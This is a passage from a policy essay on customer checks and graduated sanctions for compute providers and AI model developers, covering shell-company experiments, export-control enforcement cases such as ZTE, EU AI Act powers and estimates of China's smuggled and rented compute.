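Corporate service providers, which form companies for clients, have long had to check who those clients are, and international standards require them to identify a company's real owner. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether providers do this in a 2011–2012 experiment, reported in *Global Shell Games*. Posing as customers, they sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 providers in 182 countries, asking for companies that nobody could trace to their owners. They used 21 invented identities, according to Sharman's 2014 guest post on the Global Anticorruption Blog, also titled *Global Shell Games*.

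In 48% of the replies, providers did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they did not ask for any identity documents. Providers in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. The researchers measured only what providers wrote by email, so some might have asked for documents before completing a sale. Still, a customer who wanted anonymity would have found a provider quickly.

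The team varied the emails at random to see what changed providers' behaviour. Some came from a low-risk customer, while others suggested corruption or terrorist financing, mentioned the rules or offered extra money. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) reports that hints of terrorism led fewer providers to offer anonymous companies, but also led fewer to follow the rules. Signs of corruption reduced both replies and compliance. According to *Global Shell Games*, telling providers about the rules made no difference, even when the email mentioned penalties. When customers offered to pay extra to avoid the rules, far fewer providers asked for certified documents.

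The three researchers later ran a similar test on thousands of banks and other intermediaries. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, reported in *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) that these firms were still willing to accept customers who might pose a high risk of financial crime.

Assessments of anti-money-laundering rules as a whole are also discouraging. Pol (2020), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, estimated that the rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances and cost more than a hundred times what authorities recover. The estimate relies on rough figures for total criminal money, and the amount recovered doesn't include the benefit of crimes that the rules deter or help police solve. But the cost is clearly high, with Egan and Heim citing an industry estimate that financial institutions spent $274.1 billion on compliance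 in 2022.

Automated identity checks, which typically compare a photographed document with a selfie, also reject honest people. Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues tested five commercial products on 3,991 people in *A Large-Scale Study of Performance and Equity of Commercial Remote Identity Verification Technologies across Demographics* (2024). Only two performed equally well for all demographic groups in the study. One product that treated the groups alike still wrongly rejected about 10.5% of people, and another rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often. The study measured how often the products rejected genuine applicants, so it doesn't show how many impostors they would catch. Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that websites were already offering AI-generated photos of fake IDs.

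### Few compute customers, many API users

Large compute customers are easier to check than bank customers because there are few of them. Egan and Heim point out that orders of the size they considered cost tens of millions of dollars and usually involve a sales team. A provider can afford to interview the directors, trace the source of funds and, as banks sometimes do for risky clients, commission an intelligence report on the owners. The provider also keeps seeing how the customer uses the chips, whereas an incorporation agent may hear little from a client after the sale.

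The provider's incentives are less favourable. Corporate service providers relaxed their checks for customers who offered a premium, and a cloud provider might do the same for a customer with a $50 million contract. Enforcement can change this. US regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. According to Egan and Heim, reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Mentioning penalties in an email had no such effect on the firms in the shell-company experiment, so regulators that want careful checks will probably have to fine providers that neglect them.

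A shell company with false owners can lease chips from a cloud provider as easily as it can open a bank account. In 2023, Egan and Heim hoped that a new US requirement for companies to report their beneficial owners would help, but in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Providers therefore can't rely on a government registry to identify the owners of a new American company, and have to ask for evidence such as shareholder agreements and bank records.

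An API developer can't investigate every user this way. If it required a selfie check from a million people and wrongly rejected 10%, it would turn away 100,000 of them. A successful check shows only that a real person presented a valid document, and that person may be using the account for someone else. For ordinary access, a developer therefore has to rely mainly on monitoring and use identity checks to make it harder for banned users to return. It can save the more expensive checks for customers who ask for restricted tiers, where there are fewer applicants and a wrong approval could do more harm.

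## Graduated sanctions: from warning to exclusion

When a check turns up something suspicious, the gatekeeper can ask the customer a question, close the account, or do something in between. Graduated sanctions start mild and become harsher for more serious or repeated breaches, up to exclusion. The idea comes mainly from research on shared natural resources and on business regulation.

### Why punish mildly at first

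The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, forests, irrigation water or fishing grounds for generations without ruining them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described eight features that lasting arrangements tended to have, including graduated sanctions. In three Japanese mountain villages, for example, detectives patrolled the common land. A villager caught cutting grass out of season might owe the detective some cash and sake. For worse offences, the village kept the harvest and charged a fine for the return of the offender's tools and horses. It could also ostracise people and, as a last resort, expel them.

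Ostrom's explanation is that most people follow a rule as long as they believe others do too. A small fine shows the offender that someone is watching and reassures everyone else that cheats get caught. A large fine for a single violation in a bad year may only make the offender resentful and less willing to cooperate later.

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) reviewed 91 studies that had tested Ostrom's principles and found the principles well supported overall. The studies are mostly case studies, so they can't fully separate cause from effect. Mild penalties may help a community last, but a community whose members already trust each other can also manage with mild penalties. Iwasa and Lee (2013) use a mathematical model to give a more specific reason for graduated sanctions. In their model, if everyone responds to penalties in the same way, the strictest punishment produces the most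 cooperation, even when monitors make mistakes. Graduated punishment does better when people differ in how sensitive they are to punishment.

Cloud and API customers certainly differ in that way, but other parts of Ostrom's setting are missing. In her cases, the people who imposed penalties were fellow users or officials accountable to them, whereas a cloud customer has no say over its provider's enforcement team. Ostrom also limited her study to situations in which users could harm each other but couldn't do major harm to outsiders. Harm to outsiders is the main worry about frontier AI, so her evidence supports graduated sanctions for ordinary breaches but doesn't settle what to do about the worst ones.

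Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite developed a version of graduated sanctions for regulators in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They drew enforcement as a pyramid with persuasion at the wide base, where most cases should end. The layers above are warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, licence suspension and, at the tip, licence revocation. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up if the company doesn't respond, and comes down again when it does. Persuasion is cheap, and starting with it avoids antagonising companies that meant to comply. The threat of revocation matters even if the regulator rarely uses it, because companies cooperate partly to avoid harsher penalties. Ayres and Braithwaite also warned against relying on one drastic penalty. Companies know that a regulator that can only revoke licences will usually do nothing, because revocation is too harsh for most breaches.

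Robert Baldwin and Julia Black criticised the pyramid in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008). A tougher penalty won't help if a company broke a rule because it lacks money or skilled staff. The regulator also needs repeated contact with the company to see whether its last response worked. They argued that the regulator may have to go straight to the upper levels where the risk is catastrophic.

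Graduated sanctions depend on repeated contact with the same customer, which is easier to maintain with compute customers than with API users. A company that rents thousands of chips deals with its provider for months or years and can't easily start again under another name. A banned API user can open a new account, and if the developer doesn't recognise the person, the sanctions start again from the first warning. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick's *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) argues that when people can change identities freely, a community can protect itself by making newcomers earn trust, but this burdens honest newcomers. API developers do this when they give new accounts low usage limits. The identity checks they require for restricted models serve the same purpose by making a clean record harder to replace.

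### One flag, two flags, three flags

Uncertainty is a separate reason for steps. Because abuse is rare, a single flag proves little, but further flags can quickly change that. Suppose one customer in 10,000 is malicious, and a detector flags 99% of malicious customers and 1% of honest ones. A flag multiplies the odds of guilt by 99, because a malicious customer is 99 times as likely to cause one. After *n* independent flags:

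odds of guilt = (1 / 9,999) × 99^n

The table applies this to a million customers, of whom 100 are malicious. It shows how many the detector would flag every time.

| Flags in a row | Malicious customers | Honest customers | Chance that a flagged customer is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| Two | 98 | 100 | 49.5% |
| Three | 97 | 1 | 99.0% |

About half of customers flagged twice are malicious, as are nearly all of those flagged three times. One flag therefore justifies a low-effort response that produces more evidence, such as questioning the customer or looking more closely at the account. Two flags could justify suspending the suspicious activity while a person reviews it, and three could justify a ban.

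These figures assume that flags are independent, meaning that an honest customer who sets off one false alarm is no more likely than other honest customers to set off another, and a malicious customer who escapes one check is no more likely to escape the next. Real detectors often violate this assumption. Suppose the 1% of honest customers who trigger the detector are all security researchers, whose legitimate work triggers it every time. The second and third flags then add almost no information, and the chance that a flagged customer is guilty stays at about 1% however many flags accumulate. A developer that bans automatically on the third flag would ban about 10,000 honest people while believing it was 99% sure that each was guilty.

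The second check therefore needs different sources of error from the first. If a classifier has flagged the content of a customer's requests, the developer could check whether the account shares a payment card with banned accounts, or ask the customer's employer to confirm the project. Running a similar classifier adds little. A human reviewer who knows about the flag isn't fully independent either, because that knowledge may affect how they read an ambiguous request.

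### When the threat of exclusion deters

Some customers break rules because it pays, and for them the size of the expected penalty matters. In the standard economic model, which goes back to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), a customer that cares only about money will comply if:

p × (F + V) > g

Here p is the probability of detection, F the fine, V the value of the access the customer would lose, and g the customer's gain from the breach. The customer is assumed to keep g even if caught.

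Suppose a company could gain $10 million by secretly reselling compute to a forbidden customer, with a 5% chance of being caught and fined $50 million. The expected fine is 0.05 × $50 million = $2.5 million, so the breach is profitable. If the company would also lose access worth $300 million, the expected penalty rises to 0.05 × $350 million = $17.5 million, and the breach is no longer profitable. To make the breach unprofitable with fines alone, the gatekeeper would need a fine above $200 million or a detection rate above 20%.

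The result depends heavily on whether the company can switch to another provider. If another provider could replace 80% of what it lost, V would fall to $60 million and the expected cost to $5.5 million, which is less than the gain. In this example, exclusion must cost the company at least $150 million, half the full value of its access, to deter it. A provider acting alone may not be able to impose that large a loss. The threat is also weaker against a customer so large that cutting it off would hurt many others, because the customer may not believe that anyone would carry it out.

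A mild first sanction can also make breaches profitable. If the first detected breach brings only a warning, the company loses neither F nor V that time. At a 5% detection rate, it can expect to commit 20 such breaches by the time one is detected, gaining $200 million in all, and then stop after the warning. A ladder based only on how often a customer has been caught therefore lets a calculating one commit many breaches without penalty. Gatekeepers can avoid this by reserving warnings for mistakes and small breaches, and by searching their records after the first detection so that they can penalise the earlier breaches too. Cloud providers can use their billing records for this search.

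In the formula, doubling the detection rate is as useful as doubling the penalty. Daniel Nagin's review of criminal deterrence (2013) found much more consistent evidence that people respond to the certainty of punishment than to its severity. Companies may calculate more carefully than burglars do, but a gatekeeper should probably spend its enforcement budget on detection first.

### The US export-control ladder

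BIS has more steps available than any other gatekeeper for compute. The mildest are letters. BIS uses an "is informed" letter to tell a company that it needs a licence for particular goods or customers, and a warning letter to tell a company that BIS believes it broke the rules but won't seek a penalty this time.

The next sanction is a fine. DLA Piper (2025) puts the maximum civil penalty in 2025 at $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. Liability is strict, so a company can be fined for a violation it did not know about, although its ignorance may reduce the amount. Strict liability matters less under the remote-access rule, because the main licence requirement applies only if the supplier knows about the prohibited use. A supplier that asked the right questions and received convincing lies has therefore probably broken no rule, but a supplier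 that didn't ask cannot use that defence.

At the lower end of penalties, the chipmaker GlobalFoundries paid a $500,000 fine in November 2024 for sending 74 shipments, worth about $17 million, to a company on the Entity List. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains that the recipient was a testing firm chosen by one of GlobalFoundries' customers, and that a data-entry error kept it out of GlobalFoundries' screening system. The fine was about 3% of the value of the goods. GlobalFoundries had reported the shipments itself, which BIS rewards with lower penalties.

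The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went straight to the maximum penalty with Applied Materials, a US maker of chipmaking equipment. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, BIS sent the company an "is informed" letter in September 2020 about exports to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, because of the risk of military use. That December, BIS put SMIC on the Entity List. In 2021 and 2022, Applied Materials shipped ion implanters, which embed charged atoms in silicon, to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then to China without a licence. BIS valued the shipments at $126 million. In early 2026, the company agreed to pay $252 million, commission several audits of its export compliance, and certify its compliance to BIS every year.

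GlobalFoundries made a clerical mistake, while Applied Materials had a letter warning it about this customer. But the larger penalty came about four years after the last shipments, and even the maximum fine is a limited deterrent. If a seller's profit is a fraction *m* of the price, a fine of twice the price deters it only when the chance of detection exceeds *m*/2. For a product with a 40% margin, BIS would have to catch more than one illegal sale in five. If it catches fewer, deterrence has to come from the threat to the seller's future business.

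BIS can also tighten the terms on which a company trades. Under the Federal Register notice of January 2026 on chip sales to China, a seller may ship China and Macau no more than half as much of a product as it ships to customers for use in the United States. Breaking a licence condition is a violation, and BIS can suspend or revoke the licence.

Several forms of exclusion are more severe than fines and conditions. A denial order bars a named company from dealing in anything the EAR cover. *Title 15* of the Code of Federal Regulations allows BIS to use one as a punishment or a protective measure, and to write a narrower order where a complete ban would go too far. The Entity List requires anyone who supplies a listed party to get a licence, which BIS often presumes it will refuse.

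The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can add a company to the Entity List without proof that it diverted anything. *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2024) includes a firm whose evasive behaviour had prevented officials from checking what happened to its US imports, and some of whose shipments had probably gone to Russia's aerospace sector. The Unverified List is a lower level for companies BIS can't verify, and they lose access to licence exceptions. Under a policy of October 2022, BIS begins moving a company onto that list if its government blocks an inspection for 60 days, and begins moving it to the Entity List after another 60. Basing graduated sanctions on missing information suits data centres, because outsiders can't easily tell whether an operator that refuses to identify its tenants has something to hide.

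The most serious deliberate violations go to prosecutors. A conviction can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million per violation.

With the remote-access rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added consequences for whole countries. It will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, or a lower status in the US export-control system. Foreign persons involved in the evasion may face Entity List designations and temporary export prohibitions. Sanctioning a country gives its government a reason to police data centres that BIS can't easily inspect, but a careful Malaysian operator could lose its chip supply because of what other operators did.

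### Steps inside a compute contract

An operator that has to satisfy BIS needs its own powers over tenants, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing agreements may lack the information rights and protections operators now need. An operator with no contractual right to stop service risks a lawsuit from the tenant if it stops, and risks its chip supply if it continues without a licence. Katten recommends audit, suspension and termination rights, which let the operator escalate in steps.

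An operator can also take away some of a tenant's chips, a middle step that a yes-or-no permission doesn't allow. Suppose an operator with no other restricted-country customers discovers that a tenant with 1,000 H100s has a Chinese ultimate parent. If the operator cuts the tenant to 757 chips, the tenant's access falls just below the 12,000,000 TPP limit, and the operator can apply for a licence to restore the rest. The cut ends the excess from that day on but doesn't undo any earlier breach, which the operator may still have to discuss with BIS.

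### ZTE: a suspended threat carried out

ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, went through almost every step of the US ladder of sanctions within two and a half years. BIS put it on the Entity List in March 2016 for selling US technology to Iran in breach of sanctions, but allowed trade to continue under a temporary licence while the company cooperated. In March 2017, ZTE settled with three US agencies. It pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion, of which BIS suspended $300 million. BIS also imposed a seven-year denial order, but suspended it on condition that ZTE kept to the agreement.

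ZTE had told BIS that it would dismiss four senior employees and discipline 35 others. It dismissed the four, but in early 2018 it admitted that it had not sent the others their letters of reprimand and had paid nearly all of them their full bonuses. On 15 April BIS activated the denial order because of these false statements. ZTE depended on American parts, including Qualcomm's chips, and on 9 May it announced that its main business had stopped.

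President Trump then intervened, writing publicly that too many Chinese jobs were at stake and that he was working with President Xi to get ZTE back into business. Under a replacement agreement in June, ZTE paid another $1 billion and put $400 million in escrow that the government could take after a further breach. It also had to replace its board and senior management and accept a BIS-selected compliance team for ten years. BIS lifted the denial order on 13 July and replaced it with a suspended ten-year order.

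The case supports the deterrence calculation in one respect. A gatekeeper that controls something a company can't replace has more power over it than one that can only fine it. ZTE had just agreed to a fine of hundreds of millions of dollars and still misled BIS, but less than four weeks without American parts brought it close to collapse.

The ZTE case also shows the problem with drastic penalties that Ayres and Braithwaite described. BIS could have demanded the suspended $300 million first. Instead it activated the denial order, which put at risk a company with tens of thousands of employees and the sales of its American suppliers. The resulting pressure helped to end the order within three months. Supporters could say that graduated sanctions had worked, since ZTE ended up with a larger penalty, new managers and outside supervision. Critics in Congress, who tried and failed to restore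 the ban, thought the government had backed down. Another company could reasonably draw either lesson, but one important enough to feature in trade talks would be tempted to conclude that the government would back down again.

### The EU ladder for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act applies its graduated measures to model developers. Under Article 91, the European Commission can request documents and information about a general-purpose model. If the response is insufficient, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access through an API or to the source code. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to make changes to comply with the Act or to reduce a serious systemic risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

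The law provides for dialogue before the more intrusive steps. If a developer offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This process resembles the lower part of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid.

Alongside the other steps, the Commission can fine a developer under Article 101 for infringing its duties intentionally or negligently, which includes giving misleading answers to an information request or refusing access for an evaluation. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €300 million. Without the threat of a fine, a developer with something to hide could ignore an information request, which is the bottom step.

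The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties began to apply, and no fine was publicly known in early December. A fine within the first four months was unlikely because the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and let it respond. The graduated sanctions are so far mostly untested. They also don't apply directly to customers. The Commission can order a developer to reduce the risk from its model, and the developer may then have to exclude some users under its own terms.

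### The API ladder

A model developer's mildest sanction is to refuse a single request. A refusal takes less than a second and inconveniences an honest user only a little, so the developer can refuse on weak evidence. The next step is to send the request to a less capable model, which may still answer the harmless part. Beyond that, the developer can lower the customer's access tier, suspend the account, ban the customer and, in serious cases, refer the matter to the police.

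OpenAI used a lower tier to enforce a security requirement. According to Biometric Update, individual members of its cyber programme who didn't set up a hardware-backed passkey in time would return to the standard level of model access but could keep using ChatGPT. They would lose the risky part of the service because that is what the passkey protects. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* also requires applicants to answer further questions after admission. Such questions are useful after a first flag, when the chance of guilt is still low and an explanation may settle the matter.

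Anthropic described the more severe steps in November 2025, after it found a group that it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state using Claude to break into other organisations. Over ten days, it investigated the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified victims and worked with the authorities. An investigator who bans the first account at once protects the next victim but gives the attackers a reason to hide their other accounts.

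API terms usually contain no fine, so the deterrent is losing access. That can be a strong deterrent for a software company that has built its product around one model. Someone with an anonymous $20 account loses only about as much as the trouble of opening another, so no realistic detection rate would deter a determined attacker. The developer has to block that person's requests as they come in.

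The table lines up the three ladders roughly by severity.

| Severity | US export control | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | API terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question or warning | "Is informed" letter, warning letter | Information request | Refused request, question to the customer |
| Closer supervision | Licence conditions, audits, Unverified List | Evaluation of the model | Fallback to a weaker model, lower tier |
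| Money | Fine of up to twice the transaction value, or a fixed maximum if higher | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Usually none |
| Temporary exclusion | Temporary denial order | Restriction on the market | Suspension |
| Lasting exclusion | Denial order, Entity List | Withdrawal or recall | Ban |
| Criminal law | Prosecution | None under these articles | Referral to the police |

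### When one breach could be catastrophic

Graduated sanctions depend on the gatekeeper having another chance to act. If a customer resells some compute, the provider can stop the resale and charge for it. If a customer uses a model to help build a biological weapon, or downloads the weights of a dangerous model it has just trained, a harsher sanction later won't help. This is the strongest reason for departing from the graduated sequence, and Baldwin and Black made the same point about hazardous industries in general.

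The flag calculation shows where the line falls. Let P be the chance that the customer is malicious, H the harm that a suspension would prevent, and C the cost of suspending an honest customer. The gatekeeper should suspend if:

P × H > (1 − P) × C

After one flag in the earlier example, the odds are 1 to 101, so suspension makes sense when the harm it would prevent is more than 101 times its cost. Suppose a provider pauses a training run on 5,000 H100s for three days, and the chips rent for $2.50 an hour each. The pause costs $900,000, so the provider should pause the run after a single flag if the harm it would prevent exceeds about $91 million. An attack on a power grid could easily cause that much harm, though fraud or spam rarely would. Developers save their progress regularly, so an honest one loses time but not the model.

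The same inequality becomes dangerous if the gatekeeper can choose any value for H, because a large enough imagined catastrophe would justify cutting someone off on a one-in-a-million suspicion. A rival could exploit this by sending false reports about a competitor just before a product launch. A gatekeeper therefore needs a short published list of events that trigger immediate suspension, such as an attempt to copy restricted weights or a detailed request for help with a pathogen. It also needs to require some minimum of evidence that the event took place.

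If the harm is large enough that the inequality holds before any flag, the gatekeeper shouldn't rely on sanctions. With odds of 1 to 9,999 and a cost of $20,000 per excluded customer, the break-even harm is about $200 million. Above that level, the gatekeeper should withhold the ability from everyone by default and admit people after checking them, as the restricted cyber tiers do.

An urgent cut in access can also be narrow. The gatekeeper should first block actions whose effects can't be reversed. A cloud provider that suspects a forbidden training run could stop the customer from moving weights out of the data centre while the chips keep running, and pause the run only if the customer's answers are unsatisfactory. An API developer could switch off an account's cyber or biology functions without disrupting a hospital booking system that relies on it. Narrower cuts reduce C, so the gatekeeper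 can act on weaker evidence without doing much harm to innocent customers.

### Notice and appeal

The gatekeeper can suspend a customer's access immediately, before a hearing, because the suspension protects people and doesn't yet punish anyone. The hearing must follow soon, because an indefinite suspension would amount to banning the customer without proof.

US law has a model for this in the temporary denial order, which BIS can issue without first hearing the company if it shows that the order is necessary to prevent an imminent violation. The order normally lasts up to 180 days, and BIS can renew it. The company can appeal to an administrative law judge, who has ten working days to recommend a decision to a senior Commerce official, who then has five more to decide. The Supreme Court also accepted a suspension without a prior hearing in *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), where a bank regulator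 had suspended a bank's president after a grand jury indicted him. The statute entitled him to a hearing within 30 days of his request and a decision within 60 days after that. The Court thought this was quick enough, in part because the grand jury, an independent body, had already found some basis for the charge.

A classifier's flag is much weaker evidence than an indictment, so a customer suspended over a flag should get an answer sooner. For an API account, a few days seems reasonable. For compute, the provider should probably answer within the three days assumed above, since each further day costs an honest customer another $300,000. The suspension should lapse unless a second person confirms it. The provider should tell the customer at once what it has suspended, which rule it thinks the customer broke and what evidence would resolve the suspicion, but it can withhold details that would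 help an attacker avoid detection. If the suspicion was wrong, the provider should refund the customer for the lost time, both because that is fair and because it gives the provider a reason not to suspend carelessly.

Permanent sanctions need stronger safeguards, but they don't always have them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) doesn't warn a company before adding it to the Entity List. The committee that runs the list can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. Getting off BIS's Unverified List is easier because the company knows what it has to do, which is mainly to let officials verify who it is. A private developer has no constitutional duty to give anyone a hearing, so its customers have only the rights in their contracts. For the cyber tiers, those rights did not include an independent appeal in early December 2026.

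Companies need notice of a rule as much as notice of its penalty. The remote-access rule became binding on 19 November 2026, three days after its release, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that the comment period doesn't delay compliance. Existing data centres have a 90-day transition, but companies that had already supplied data centres with mainly Chinese tenants get none if BIS is right about its 2023 rule. A penalty could not have deterred sales that the sellers' lawyers had approved under the advice published at the time. To encourage these companies to come forward, BIS could respond to disclosures about those earlier sales with a warning letter, as it does for honest mistakes, and keep its fines for sales made after November 2026.

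## How far exclusion from compute can be enforced

Cutting off customers achieves little if they can get the same compute elsewhere. China is the best-documented case, because the United States has tried to keep the most advanced chips from Chinese AI developers since October 2022. These developers have five sources of compute: chips bought before the controls, weaker chips sold legally afterwards, smuggled chips, chips made in China, and chips rented abroad.

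### Five sources in one unit

Analysts convert different chips into H100 equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of Nvidia's H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a newsletter article from spring 2026, estimates all five sources in H100e. The first two rows of the table split the article's figure for legal purchases.

| Source | Median estimate, H100e | 90% range | Share of total |
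|---|---|---|---|
| Bought before the October 2022 controls | 63,000 | 395,000–570,000 with the next row | 2% |
| Weaker chips sold legally afterwards | 400,000 | See above | 14% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Rented outside China | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** | |

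The total is about 14% of the 20 million H100 equivalents that leading chip designers had sold worldwide. About half of that total came from smuggling and offshore rental.

A companion article from ChinaTalk also arrived at 2.8 million, by estimating how much compute Chinese companies need to train and run their models. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the article's method gives a minimum of about 558,000 H100e and reaches 2.8 million only by assuming that 20% of the fleet is in use on average. Assuming 30% would give 1.9 million, and assuming 15% would give 3.7 million.

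Measuring compute in H100 equivalents (H100e) also hides differences between chips. Nvidia's H20 has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed, so it counts for little in H100e, but its fast memory arguably makes it better than an H100 at running trained models. H100e may overstate Huawei's chips, since it is unclear how much of their advertised speed customers get in practice.

### Chips sold legally

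Chinese buyers acquired roughly 198,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the first controls. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 to stay within the limits by slowing the links between chips. These added computing power equal to about 155,000 H100s before BIS restricted them too in October 2023. Nvidia next released the H20, and China bought about 1.5 million of them before the US required a licence in April 2025. AMD sold a smaller number of a similar chip.

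Allowing the H800 was a serious mistake, since DeepSeek trained V3 on it. The H20 was a better compromise for limiting training, but it gave Chinese companies a lot of capacity for serving users.

Licensed sales could have made a larger difference than either. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Progress, estimated that BIS's relaxed policy of January 2026 could permit up to one million H200-class chips. According to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by 11 May, including 150,000 to Tencent. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since said it halted H200 shipments to China.

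An H200 counts as one H100e. If the approved chips were all H200s and Nvidia had delivered them, China's total compute would have risen by almost a third, more than either of the main estimates of all the compute smuggled through 2025.

### Smuggled chips

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers extrapolate from known cases. In the first detailed estimate, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, put the number smuggled to China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS based this partly on multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handled. For example, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would make 120,000. Both inputs are very uncertain. Journalists had found roughly 70 to 100 sellers, some with a few dozen chips and others with thousands.

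Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extended this work in April with two estimates. The supply-side estimate, which had a median of about 530,000 H100e, was made by listing cases in which chips had allegedly left legitimate channels and adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The other was based on the Chinese resale market and had a median of about 700,000. Combining the two gave 660,000.

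| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | About 20,000–800,000 | Model based on known cases and sellers |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000–1.3 million | CNAS figure for 2024 plus a simulation of 2025 |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000–1.6 million | Average of diversion and resale models |

The three estimates aren't independent, since the other two build on CNAS's work. Epoch AI's two models also share some cases, so its range may be too narrow. The most important unknown is the share of smuggling that becomes known. Epoch AI's central assumption is about a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

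A few large cases strongly influence the estimates. Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions totals about 282,000 H100 equivalents, and two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of it. When the Supermicro charges became public, ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000.

US prosecutors accuse a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two colleagues of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. According to Epoch AI, the indictment states that $510 million worth reached China, though other passages suggest that prosecutors believe at least half of the total did. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes a second set of arrests in March 2026, involving 750 servers worth about $170 million. Epoch AI also lists a plea deal covering 1,776 H100-class chips believed to have reached China.

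Other cases are much smaller. Fortune (2026) reports on a Florida scheme that prosecutors say sent 400 A100s to China, or about 126 H100 equivalents. Officers stopped two more shipments, one of ten supercomputers with H100s and one of 50 H200s. Seizures on that scale barely affect a flow of hundreds of thousands of chips. Shutting down a large intermediary could reduce the flow far more, if new ones don't take its place.

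Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. Nvidia counted the company's equipment and found the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing 50,000 may not have gone to China, and The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) reports that Megaspeed denies diverting any. BIS put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, about a year after the Commerce Department handed its investigation to the Justice Department.

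### Chips rented abroad

ChinaTalk's estimate of about one million rented H100 equivalents is the largest in its table and the least certain. It starts with reported projects, above all Oracle and ByteDance's cluster in Johor, Malaysia. It adds Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia, rentals in other regions, and an allowance for unreported leases. The four big American cloud companies declined to tell ChinaTalk how much of their compute serves Chinese firms.

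Barron's reported that Tencent had secured 15,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through the Japanese provider Datasection, according to ARI (2026), an advocacy group that was asking the Senate to pass the Remote Access Security Act. If these are B200s, the deal provides 540 million TPP, 45 times the threshold in the remote-access rule.

Other estimates of the scale differ. The Institute for Progress projected before the rule that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. ChinaTalk's estimate for the spring was already 36%. King (2026) calculated in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that even a modest share of American cloud compute could be raising China's total by more than 60%, but this calculation assumes a share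 rather than counting actual rentals.

*China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, reports that many Chinese labs have trained models in countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can train large models on compute abroad because of the delay in communicating over long distances. But the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other inside the data centre, so their distance from the developer's office matters little.

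Companies began responding before the rule was released. On 12 November, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) carried a Reuters report that Chinese developers were trying to reserve capacity abroad. In the week of the rule's release, bankers were reconsidering a loan to Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company that planned to buy Nvidia chips to serve ByteDance. Aolani said it was working to stay compliant. An analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis expected the rule to end most remote access by Chinese labs. Industry insiders told the Journal that labs were looking for capacity in the United States and Europe through companies without obvious Chinese ties, but said this was risky and large clusters would be hard to find.

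*Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Singapore's government was studying the details of the rule and consulting affected firms. The government has neither rejected the rule nor promised to enforce it. In a joint statement quoted in Mediafax's *SUA iau măsuri pentru a bloca accesul de la distanță al Chinei*, two ministries said officials had discussed with the US how to make trusted access easier for Singapore companies. Malaysia may have more to lose. It gained most from the region's data centre boom, which depended partly on Chinese customers, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*.

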